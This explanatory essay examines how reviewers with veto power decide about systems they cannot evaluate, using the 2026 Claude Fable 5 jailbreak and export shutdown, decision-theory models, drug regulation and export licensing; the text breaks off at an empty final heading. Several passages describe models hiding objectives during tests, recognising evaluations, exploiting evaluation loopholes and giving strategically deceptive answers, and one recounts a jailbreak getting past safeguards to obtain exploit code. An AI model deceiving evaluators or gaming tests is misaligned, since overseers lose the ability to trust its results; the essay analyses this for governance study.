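# Approval authority held by reviewers who cannot evaluate the system

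## Who can say no, and what they are able to check

Approval authority is the power to stop a product, study, export or release until the holder agrees to it. Governments, universities and companies use it as a safety measure. The reviewer is the person or body that holds this power or formally advises whoever holds it. Reviewers usually know less about the thing under review than the applicant, who may be a drug company, an exporter, a researcher or an AI developer. Often they know too little to check the applicant's technical claims, but the decision must still be yes or no.

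The US Commerce Department faced a decision of this sort in June 2026. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and its cloud computing supplier, then found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to point out security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the Thursday night and that hours of argument followed on the Friday, along with, according to a source at Anthropic, a demand to take both models down within 90 minutes. That evening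 an order under export control law barred all foreign nationals, inside the country or out, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everybody. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export control powers of its kind.

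Officials needed to know whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it did not, because other public models could find the same simple flaws without any bypass, and complained that the order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Officials who spoke to reporters focused on Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness", and Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official making much the same complaint. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick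 said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, and a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.

Lutnick could not test that determination himself, but his department employs people who test models, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic also pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before they should act. The Secretary therefore faced a technical question without an accepted technical way of answering it.

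### Judging the system, or judging the people behind it

Direct evaluation means judging the system itself, by testing it or examining the evidence about it. CAISI's tests and Moussouris's reading of the Amazon report were both direct evaluations. Indirect evaluation means judging the people, procedures or documents behind the system. An official who concludes that a company is reckless has evaluated its model indirectly. This is reasonable, because a developer that dismisses one reported flaw may well dismiss the next, but it doesn't show whether this particular jailbreak was dangerous.

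Documents blur the line. A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer who works through the argument and the evidence is evaluating directly. A reviewer who merely notes that a safety case exists and looks thorough is evaluating indirectly, and that may be a worse bet than it used to be. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case was once sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. Hurried schedules and AI-written documents have weakened the inference, because a text can now hang together without anybody having understood it. (Their paper proposes a remedy and tries it on two scenarios; it does not measure how often such hollow documents turn up.)

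A reviewer can err by approving something unsafe, which is a false approval, or by refusing or delaying something safe, which is a false refusal. If Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers a new capability, leaving Fable 5 online would have been a false approval. Anthropic reports that every model it tried, including its older and weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. If that comparison settles the matter, the shutdown was a false refusal that left users without the model for almost three weeks. The public evidence tends to support Anthropic's account, though most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert to whom Anthropic chose to show the report.

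### Why a reviewer cannot check

Sometimes the reviewer lacks expertise that someone elsewhere has. Institutional review boards (IRBs), the US committees that must approve research on human subjects before it starts, often have this problem. Bruce Gordon, who chairs the boards at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, told Kusterbeck (2026), in *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise*, that a board would need 147 members to cover every conceivable topic. When he inspects other boards, he asks how they would review a trial in pediatric neuro-ophthalmology if none of their members specialized in it, and he hopes to hear that they would bring in a specialist.

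AI regulators have the same gap on a larger scale. *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), lists a lack of technical expertise among the main weaknesses of existing agencies. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and concludes, as a rough first approximation, that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described the American testing centre as tiny and without a permanent leader. More funding and recruitment would considerably narrow the gap.

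Even an expert cannot evaluate a system without access to the evidence. Stein and colleagues therefore treat an auditor's competence and access as separate requirements. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, identifies what is missing for specific claims. To check a developer's claim that its model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts, a reviewer needs the set of attempts, the written principles used to train the model, the rules for scoring a refusal and the version of the model that was tested. Typically the developer keeps the attempts under embargo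 and does not supply the scoring rules. For a claim that a model poses low risk to critical infrastructure, the usual gaps are a vague method and testers who all work for the developer.

Anthropic announced that its new safeguard blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's testers could try the safeguard themselves, while the public received only the percentage. Laws and contracts can grant this kind of access, and have done so in other industries.

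The main obstacle for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is that nobody yet has a reliable way to check some of the properties in question. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the core argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and the standard way to look for one is to observe the model in many situations. But a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so a reviewer cannot tell from the record which kind of model was tested.

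A little probability makes the point exact. After a model passes a test, the odds that it has a hidden objective are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio:

P(pass | hidden objective) ÷ P(pass | no hidden objective)

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a one in ten chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a model without one always passes the tests. If a model with a hidden objective would pass the whole set only half the time, a clean record lowers the chance to one in nineteen. If such a model can always recognise a test and behave well during it, a clean record leaves the chance at one in ten, however many tests of the same kind the reviewer adds.

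Real models are somewhere between those two cases and are moving toward the worse one. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations than they used to, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that laboratory results predict real-world behaviour poorly even when models can't tell they are being tested.

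Testing is still useful. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to put bounds on its bias. They object to treating such tests as enough to show that something is absent when the stakes are very high, and a reviewer deciding whether to release a frontier model needs some claims of that kind.

Giving outside verifiers more access to models may not supply the method they lack for detecting hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99% of strategically deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Outside verifiers working under current rules do not have the access to run such probes. If the results carried over to every kind of hidden objective, granting that access would solve most of the problem. But Seth and Sankarapu judge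 that the study of models' internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap. Researchers also build and check probes on examples they already know to be honest or deceptive, and no such examples exist for an objective that nobody has discovered.

Engineers know how to load an aircraft wing until it breaks, and statisticians know how to run a randomised trial of a new drug. An agency that hires them therefore gains a working method as well as staff. Hiring experts in frontier AI would not give it an equivalent way to test alignment, that is, whether a model's aims match its developer's. The Singapore Consensus recounts that Apollo Research, a firm that specialises in testing models for deception, tested one Claude model and concluded that the tests gave no reliable evidence of alignment. A government that hired all of Apollo's staff would gain people who can find dangerous capabilities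 and recognise claims that go beyond their evidence, but it would still lack a reliable test of alignment.

A milder form of the same lack was central to the June dispute. Amazon's researchers, Anthropic's engineers and CAISI's testers all had expertise and could run the model, but they had no common measure of how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes and how easily other people could obtain it. The measure would apply to some of the companies drafting it.

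### Four kinds of reviewer

An institutional review board (IRB) works for a hospital, a university or a commercial sponsor of research. Federal rules require at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members read the study protocol, the scientific background that the researchers supply and the consent form, so they judge a plan. Outside consultants can explain unfamiliar science to the board but cannot vote. A study that needs IRB approval cannot start without it, and the institution's own officials cannot overrule a refusal.

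Civil servants at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, share applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can object. The reviewers see the exporter's description of the item, the buyer and the intended use, and sometimes intelligence about the buyer. Their decision is binding, and shipping without a required licence is illegal.

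The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are panels of outside experts, mostly physicians, scientists and statisticians, often with a consumer or patient representative. Members get briefing documents from the company and from FDA staff, question both at a largely public meeting, and vote on questions the agency has written. The vote influences the FDA's decision but does not bind it, so officials can approve a drug the panel voted against or reject one it favoured.

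Safety boards at AI companies follow no common pattern. A safety board here is any body inside or attached to a company that can delay or block a model's release, or that advises on it. In 2024, when OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay launches, the members were four of the company's directors: a professor of machine learning, a technology executive, a retired general and a corporate lawyer. Under the chip maker NVIDIA's framework, as summarized by Bengio and colleagues, the highest-risk models go to an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, and models in the tier below go to the head of a business unit. Boards like these mostly see what the company's staff prepare for them. Whether their decisions are binding depends largely on rules the company wrote.

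Many of these reviewers have to decide on matters they cannot evaluate directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that no mechanism exists to confirm AI companies' safety claims with confidence, so everyone else must either take the companies at their word or rely on unreliable signals, such as how trustworthy the leadership seems. Taking the applicant's word while formally keeping the decision is deference. Relying on a signal often means using a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the property that matters, such as using the amount of computing power spent on training to judge danger. A reviewer can also turn down a whole class of cases because the safe ones look just like the unsafe ones, which is blanket refusal. Does giving a veto to people who cannot check the system produce blanket refusal, deference or reliance on proxies, and what determines which?

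## Why an uninformed reviewer refuses, defers or uses a proxy

Whether an uninformed reviewer refuses, defers or uses a proxy depends largely on how often the systems they receive are safe, how bad it is to approve an unsafe system compared with refusing a safe one, and how well the available evidence separates safe systems from unsafe ones. A small model with invented numbers shows how changing any of these factors changes the decision.

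### A small model of the decision

Approving a safe system gains 1, approving an unsafe one loses L, and refusing gains and loses nothing. L is therefore the number of false refusals that would cost as much as one false approval. If the reviewer thinks a system is safe with probability p, approving it is worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive, and the reviewer should therefore approve, when the odds that the system is safe, p ÷ (1 − p), are greater than L.

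Suppose 80% of the systems submitted are safe, so the odds that any one is safe are 4 to 1. A reviewer without usable evidence has to apply those odds to every application and treat them all alike. If L is 10, approving is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 on average, so the reviewer refuses everything, including the 80% that are safe. If L is 3, approving is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the reviewer approves everything. This in effect defers to the applicant, who decides which systems are released by choosing which to submit. The two reviewers know the same amount about the systems and act differently only because they have different amounts to lose.

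If a reviewer also has a test that 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. This raises the odds from 4 to 19, which leaves a 5% chance that the system is unsafe. The reviewer with L at 10 can now approve whatever passes and refuse the rest, for an average gain of 0.45 per approval. The reviewer has to know the two pass rates but doesn't need to understand the system or why the test works, which is most of the appeal of a proxy.

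Then developers learn to tune unsafe systems to the test, and 60% of those systems pass. (Thresholds on chip performance or training compute encourage similar tuning.) The odds that a passing system is safe fall to 4 × 0.95 ÷ 0.60, about 6.3. A reviewer who knows this goes back to refusing everything, so developers of safe systems lose approval because others gamed the test. A reviewer who doesn't know keeps approving systems that pass, believing that 5% of them are unsafe when about 14% are. Each approval now loses 0.5 on average. That reviewer would do better without the test, because they would then refuse everything and lose nothing.

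| What the reviewer has | Odds of safety | L = 3 | L = 10 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 4 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| A pass on the honest test | 19 | approve | approve | refuse |
| A pass on the gamed test, with the gaming known | 6.3 | approve | refuse | refuse |

With L at 10, the test stops being useful once more than 38% of unsafe systems pass. Even without proof of gaming, a reviewer who thinks the pass rate for unsafe systems is equally likely to be 20% or 60% should refuse, because the average of 40% gives odds of only 9.5 to 1 that a passing system is safe. The gamed test still has some value for a reviewer with little to lose. At L = 3, approving only what passes is worth 0.4 per application, against 0.2 for approving everything.

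The last column of the table shows a reviewer who is blamed for false approvals. In this example, a false approval is a loss of 10 for the public but 20 for the reviewer, counting a ruined career and a congressional hearing. The reviewer therefore needs odds above 20 to approve a system. Passing the honest test gives odds of only 19, so the reviewer refuses even the systems that pass, and the public forgoes a gain of 0.36 per application.

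Drug regulation suggests that reviewers will be blamed more for false approvals than for false refusals, because the public is likely to find out about a false approval but usually never hears of a false refusal. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, recount two cases. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to it. Critics of the FDA say that its slowness over heart drugs called beta-blockers caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting point out that no rigorous statistics support this figure. They also leave false refusals out of their own data analysis, partly because it is almost impossible to find out which drugs regulators everywhere have wrongly refused.

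### Formal and real authority

The reviewer who approves everything still has the legal power to refuse. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a principal (a board of directors, say) and an agent (the management) have to pick one of several projects, or none. Each puts effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. When the principal is informed she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. When only the agent is informed he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how far their interests coincide. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

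E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The second term represents rubber-stamping. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal because it benefits her on average, while a project she picked blindly might be a disaster. If she is informed 20% of the time and the agent 90% of the time, the agent gets his own choice in 72% of cases, although she formally decides every one.

Several ordinary conditions lower E. A principal who supervises many agents has less attention for each, and one who trusts the agent has less reason to investigate. In a version of the model where she investigates only after the proposal arrives, a short deadline makes her investigation cursory, and she skips it if she trusts the agent enough. A reviewer can therefore come to defer without deciding to.

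But the result depends on an assumption that fails in safety review. In the main model, any project the agent would propose leaves the principal at least as well off as doing nothing, so saying yes is never a serious mistake. In safety review, approving an unsafe system causes a loss of L. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the candidate projects would harm the principal, she can withhold approval until the agent shows her evidence that rules that project out. This makes her veto useful even though she starts out knowing nothing.

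For this to work, the evidence has to be what they call hard information, which the other party can verify at no cost. Soft information is anything the other party can't verify, and it amounts to a suggestion. Whether a document is hard or soft depends on who is reading it. A log of test results may be hard information for an engineer and soft for a corporate lawyer on the same safety board. The lawyer then has only the odds to go on, and will defer or refuse depending on how much is at stake. Urgency doesn't always favour the applicant. In June 2026, officials with about a day to consider a possibly serious danger ordered foreign users off Fable 5.

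Closer checking can also make the applicant less careful. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who expects the principal to overrule him gains less from investigating, so he investigates less. They contrast this with the monitoring of embezzlers or tax cheats, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing and more checking improves behaviour. Safety review resembles both cases. Inspection should deter a developer from concealing a failed test, which is plain wrongdoing. But thinking up untested risks takes initiative, and a developer may leave that to a reviewer who appears to be doing it already, which makes things worse if the reviewer can't do it.

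### What the applicant's word is worth

Deferring to applicants would do no harm if they recommended only safe systems. The model can treat a recommendation as another test, with its own pass rates for safe and unsafe systems. An applicant who wants approval regardless of safety recommends 100% of both, so its recommendation doesn't change the odds that a system is safe.

Most applicants care somewhat about avoiding a disaster, since it would hurt them too. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an informed party can convey when its interests partly match the decision maker's and it can say anything without penalty. In equilibrium, the informed party reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests are, the more informative the report can be.

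In a simple case, a system's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the reviewer wants restrictions equal to the danger, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. The developer can then credibly say only whether the danger is below or above 0.7. The reviewer responds to "below" with restrictions of 0.35 and to "above" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose system is exactly at 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so developers on either side of 0.7 have no reason to lie about which side they are on. They would have reason to understate the danger in any more precise report, and the reviewer, knowing that, wouldn't believe it. If the developer wants restrictions lower by 0.25 or more, it can't credibly say anything about the danger.

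The reviewer in this theory needs a good idea of how far the applicant's interests diverge from the public's, but no technical skill. A safety board made up of the developer's own directors may well underestimate that divergence.

Besides making claims, applicants can provide evidence, and if they can't forge it, a sceptical reviewer may be able to make them disclose all of it. Suppose a trusted laboratory gives every system a safety score from 1 to 5, developers may publish or withhold their scores, and each wants the reviewer to think as well of its system as possible. If nobody published, the reviewer would assume the average, 3, so a developer with a 5 gains by publishing. The withheld scores then range from 1 to 4 and average 2.5, so a developer with a 4 publishes too. Developers with a 3 and then those with a 2 publish for the same reason, until any developer still withholding its score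 must have a 1.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that this kind of full disclosure can happen with only one interested party, provided the decision maker reasons strategically and is well informed about what matters in the decision and what that party wants. If the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, even competition between several interested parties is not generally enough to bring out the truth, though it works better when their interests are sharply opposed.

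The chain of disclosure works only if the reviewer can understand what is disclosed at each step. If the reviewer can't tell a 5 from a 2, the developer with a 5 gains nothing by publishing, and the chain never starts. The reviewer also has to notice what is missing. Someone who has never heard of tests for hidden objectives won't notice when a safety case omits them. Even a reviewer who notices can rarely tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result. A reviewer who insists on scepticism under these conditions has to assume the worst about every developer and refuse them all.

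### When the applicant chooses the tests

Full disclosure protects even an expert reader less than it seems to, because the applicant usually decides what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. The law makes him report everything he finds, but he chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

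If an investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The prosecutor discloses how the investigation works and what it found, so a judge who sees an incriminating result correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50%, and convicts. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent.

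The same calculation works in the approval model. With L at 10, the applicant's best test is one that every safe system and 40% of the unsafe ones pass. The odds that a system is safe after it passes are then exactly 10, the minimum for approval. The applicant gets 88% of its systems approved, and the reviewer is on average no better off than if they had refused everything. If more unsafe systems could pass, this reviewer would refuse, because they know the pass rates. If the reviewer didn't know the pass rates, the applicant would have no reason to stop at 40%.

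Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, find a similar outcome when the applicant can't tailor the test. Their applicant pays for research as it proceeds, and the results are public. The reviewer would approve immediately once the probability of a good product reached what they call the myopic cutoff, which is the approval rule of the model above. With L at 10, the cutoff is 10 in 11, about 91%. The applicant stops researching as soon as the probability reaches the cutoff, and gives up earlier if the results are bad enough that further research isn't worth the money.

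That is what happens if the applicant can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request. If the reviewer can send the applicant back for more evidence, the reviewer holds out for a higher standard, and the applicant abandons doubtful products sooner because getting them approved costs more. Both do better if the reviewer commits to a standard in advance. The best standard to commit to is stricter than the myopic cutoff but more lenient than the one the reviewer would otherwise hold out for, because leniency keeps applicants researching. Henry and Ottaviani match the three arrangements to three periods of American drug regulation: its early days, the period after the 1938 law that made companies submit safety data, and the period after the 1962 amendments that let the FDA set standards before trials began.

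If research were free and delay did no harm, commitment in advance would eliminate both kinds of error. But trials are expensive, which largely reverses the ranking of the arrangements. A reviewer who doesn't pay for the research tends to ask for too much of it, and Henry and Ottaviani find that society can do better by leaving the applicant in charge. They define society's welfare as the reviewer's plus the applicant's, so their conclusion holds for AI only if the reviewer's welfare reflects the full harm of an unsafe release.

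All of this assumes that the reviewer can follow the research as it happens. The outcome is the same if the applicant sees its results first and discloses them later, provided the reviewer can see how long the research lasted. For example, an unsafe system that passes a test 20% of the time will pass at least one of four independent attempts 59% of the time. A developer who runs the test four times and reports the best result has gamed it almost exactly as badly as in the model, without changing the system. A reviewer who sees only the reported pass can't detect this, however well they understand the test.

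Unlike real people, the judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* never misreads the odds. In an experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, some participants acted as researchers, who could use private information to select a favourable sample, and others acted as evaluators, who decided whether to approve. The researchers manipulated their samples much as theory predicts and always benefited from being able to, but the evaluators' behaviour departed significantly from the theory.

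The approval rule also affects which products are submitted. The worked model assumed that 80% of submitted systems were safe, but a reviewer known to approve everything will attract worse ones. At L = 3, once the safe share drops below 75%, that reviewer should switch to refusing everything. Carpenter and Ting built their model around this feedback. In it, a firm knows more than the regulator about its product's quality and can run up to two trials, whose results are public. It can apply for approval, at a cost, or withdraw.

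To illustrate with numbers that fit the model's assumptions, suppose the regulator's minimum quality is 0.39 and a product succeeds in its first trial. Its expected quality is now 0.44 if the firm's private information was good and 0.33 if it was poor, in which case only a second success would raise it to 0.40. The regulator sees one success either way, so she should approve only if at least about half of such applications come from firms with good private information. If too many firms with weaker products would also apply, she refuses just enough applications at random to make rushing a weaker product to review unattractive. She can keep out the worst products this way, but not those slightly below standard, and she also rejects some good ones.

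A higher application fee makes each application more credible, so the regulator approves more of them and makes more false approvals. Expensive trials tempt firms with weak products to apply early, so the regulator refuses more of the early applications. After a long run of trials, high trial costs instead lead the regulator to refuse fewer applications, because a firm that has kept paying for trials must believe in its product. Carpenter and Ting found support in FDA drug approvals for one surprising prediction, that under certain conditions regulators make fewer false approvals of larger firms' products.

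The regulator knows little about the product at the start, but she understands the trials perfectly and knows how many there were. Without this knowledge of the trials, she could still refuse approval at random, but she wouldn't know how often to refuse.

### Choosing between experts

A reviewer who can't read the evidence may be able to ask someone who can, but then has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identifies five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the arguments the two experts put forward, the number of other experts who agree with each, third-party assessments of their competence (such as credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

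An expert's interests are probably the easiest thing for a reviewer to check. A reviewer doesn't need to understand jailbreaks to see that it matters who picked Katie Moussouris to read Amazon's report. An expert's arguments are harder to check. A novice who can't follow the reasoning can still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some evidence of who knows more. But it is also evidence of who has practised debating, and a developer can afford to hire good debaters.

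Novices can judge an expert by track record when they can check the outcomes without understanding the method. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse, and anyone can look up on the day to see whether it happens. There is no set day on which anyone can check an expert's prediction that a model will not help anybody build a weapon. If the harm is rare even when a system is unsafe, years without a disaster are weak evidence that the expert who approved it is reliable.

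The philosophers disagree most about how much the number of agreeing experts should count. In the model, one adviser who endorses 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones raises the odds from 4 to 19. A second adviser of the same quality who judges independently raises them to about 90, enough for even the frightened reviewer with L at 20. If the second adviser repeats the first, the odds stay at 19. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers would agree with whatever he said, so their agreement adds no evidence to his word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. The reply has some merit, since a follower who chose a leader carefully does provide evidence about that leader. For an approval decision, the practical question is where the experts got their information. If ten specialists have all read the developer's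 summary and none has tested the system, their agreement should count as closer to one independent opinion than to ten.

Each of Goldman's tests requires a little of the expertise that the novice lacks. A reviewer has to know which credential is relevant, whether a past success was difficult, and whether two experts really disagree or are answering different questions. In a mature field, professional and licensing bodies make many of these judgments, but a reviewer in a new field has to make more of them alone.

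### What drug approval takes for granted

People who want governments to license advanced AI often point to the FDA as the model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what the FDA's system needs to work. They define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator makes firms run tests and then uses the data to decide what those firms may do next. Firms test more than they otherwise would because approval depends on it, and the regulator can see what they tested.

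The regulator needs to be able to identify the product, which for a drug is a molecule. It has to know who the firms are and when they are running trials. Above all, it needs risks that it can measure, such as liver damage. Researchers have studied for decades how drugs cause liver damage, doctors can detect it, and trials are often large enough to show how frequent it is. The regulator can therefore estimate something like the 80% and the 20% in the model.

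Frontier AI suits approval regulation less well than drugs do. Developers and their customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, so the version in use may differ from the one the regulator tested. A drug that fails its trials sits harmlessly on a shelf, but thieves can copy and run an unreleased model. Nobody can assign a probability to some of the harms people worry about most, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty, and Carpenter and Ezell think there may be other harms that nobody has yet imagined. They consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle, along with the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development.

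Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, assume that a regulator decides on the basis of "observable, unbiased and non-anticipable experiments". AI developers can run tests in private and choose which ones to report, so their tests may not be observable or unbiased. The third condition raises a problem that drug regulators don't face, because some AI models, unlike drugs, can detect when they are being tested.

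The FDA falls short of its own ideal too. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. Carpenter and Ezell don't think the obstacles for AI are permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could tell a regulator when someone is building one. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside the statistics and pharmacology it depends on. Government testers were already examining frontier models in 2026, which helps with observability. Measuring the risks takes longer, and until someone does it, a reviewer has to guess the probabilities that the approval rule requires.

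## Refusal and delay: export control review

A reviewer who can't tell whether something is safe may also put off the decision. Exporters accuse the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of doing this with export licences. According to official figures, the average decision took more than twice as long in 2025 as in 2021. It is harder to establish whether the delay amounts to a refusal, and whether a lack of expertise causes the delay.

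### How an ordinary licence works

Before applying for a licence, an exporter classifies the item against the Commerce Control List, which consists largely of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. For AI chips, the classification depends on performance thresholds. The classification, destination, buyer and intended use together determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

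If so, the exporter files an application online. A BIS licensing officer has nine days for an initial review, according to the timetable summarized in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The officer can then refer the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. Each recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If the departments agree, BIS records the decision. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee drawn from those three departments and Commerce, and then if necessary to a committee of assistant secretaries. BIS must settle the application or refer it to the President within 90 days. The clock stops only in a few circumstances, such as while officials wait for the exporter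 to answer a question.

Few cases go beyond the first round. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, officials processed 37,943 applications that year. They approved 85%, returned 13% without action and denied 2%. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, about one in sixty, and 45 of those went on to the assistant secretaries.

An approval rate of 85% is little evidence that officials defer to exporters, because exporters screen themselves first. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that applying is slow and expensive, so a firm that expects a denial usually doesn't apply.

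Officials mostly judge from documents. An engineer can evaluate an item from its specifications, but they don't show what the buyer will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send staff to check in person. They completed 1,840 of these checks worldwide in fiscal 2025, but only 54 were done before the goods shipped, according to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

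The other departments sometimes have even less information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS did not give those departments ready access to everything it knew about an application, because the information was spread across several classified and unclassified systems. Officials outside BIS told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed conditions from a licence after everyone had agreed on them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

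### Waiting as a form of refusal

The slowdown began well before the current administration took office. The figures below for 2020 and 2021 come from *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, a summary of official data by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The South China Morning Post reported the 2022 figure, which came from Alan Estevez, then head of BIS. The rest come from the bureau's reports.

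| Period | Applications processed | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 37,895 | 23 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 41,446 | 26 |
| Fiscal 2022 | not given | about 40 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 |
| Calendar 2024 | not given | 60 |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 |

BIS presents the 62 days as a success, since the legal limit is 90 and the government was shut down for 43 days late in the year. Exporters describe much longer waits. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation carried by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In CSIS's survey from January to March 2026, 56% of firms put their average wait at more than 180 days. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing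 regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years.

Both surveys come from people with an interest in faster licences. CSIS recruited respondents through trade associations and had only 31 usable responses, two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry. It warns that firms with bad experiences were more likely to answer.

But the official average could also be accurate and still leave out long delays, because it covers only applications that officials have finished processing. If they decide 90 applications in 40 days each and leave ten more unanswered for a year, the average processing time is 40 days. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, which would keep them out of the average.

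For the exporter, a long enough wait has much the same effect as a denial. More than half of the firms in CSIS's survey said they had lost business because of delays, and several had stopped pursuing some opportunities because they couldn't predict when a licence would arrive. A reviewer who fears blame has a reason to delay rather than deny, because someone has to defend a denial. The exporter can also appeal a denial to the under secretary who heads BIS, but has nothing to appeal until there is a decision.

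Waiting makes sense if the reviewer is likely to learn something in the meantime. An intelligence report on a buyer, or the exporter's answer to a technical question, may allow an officer to approve an export they would otherwise have to refuse. But several of CSIS's respondents said that applications for China were being held at the final approval stage until the bureau's leaders issued policy guidance. By then the licensing officers and other departments should have finished their reviews, so they would learn little more about the item by waiting. If the respondents are right, the bureau is refusing those applications without saying so.

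### Staff, expertise or policy

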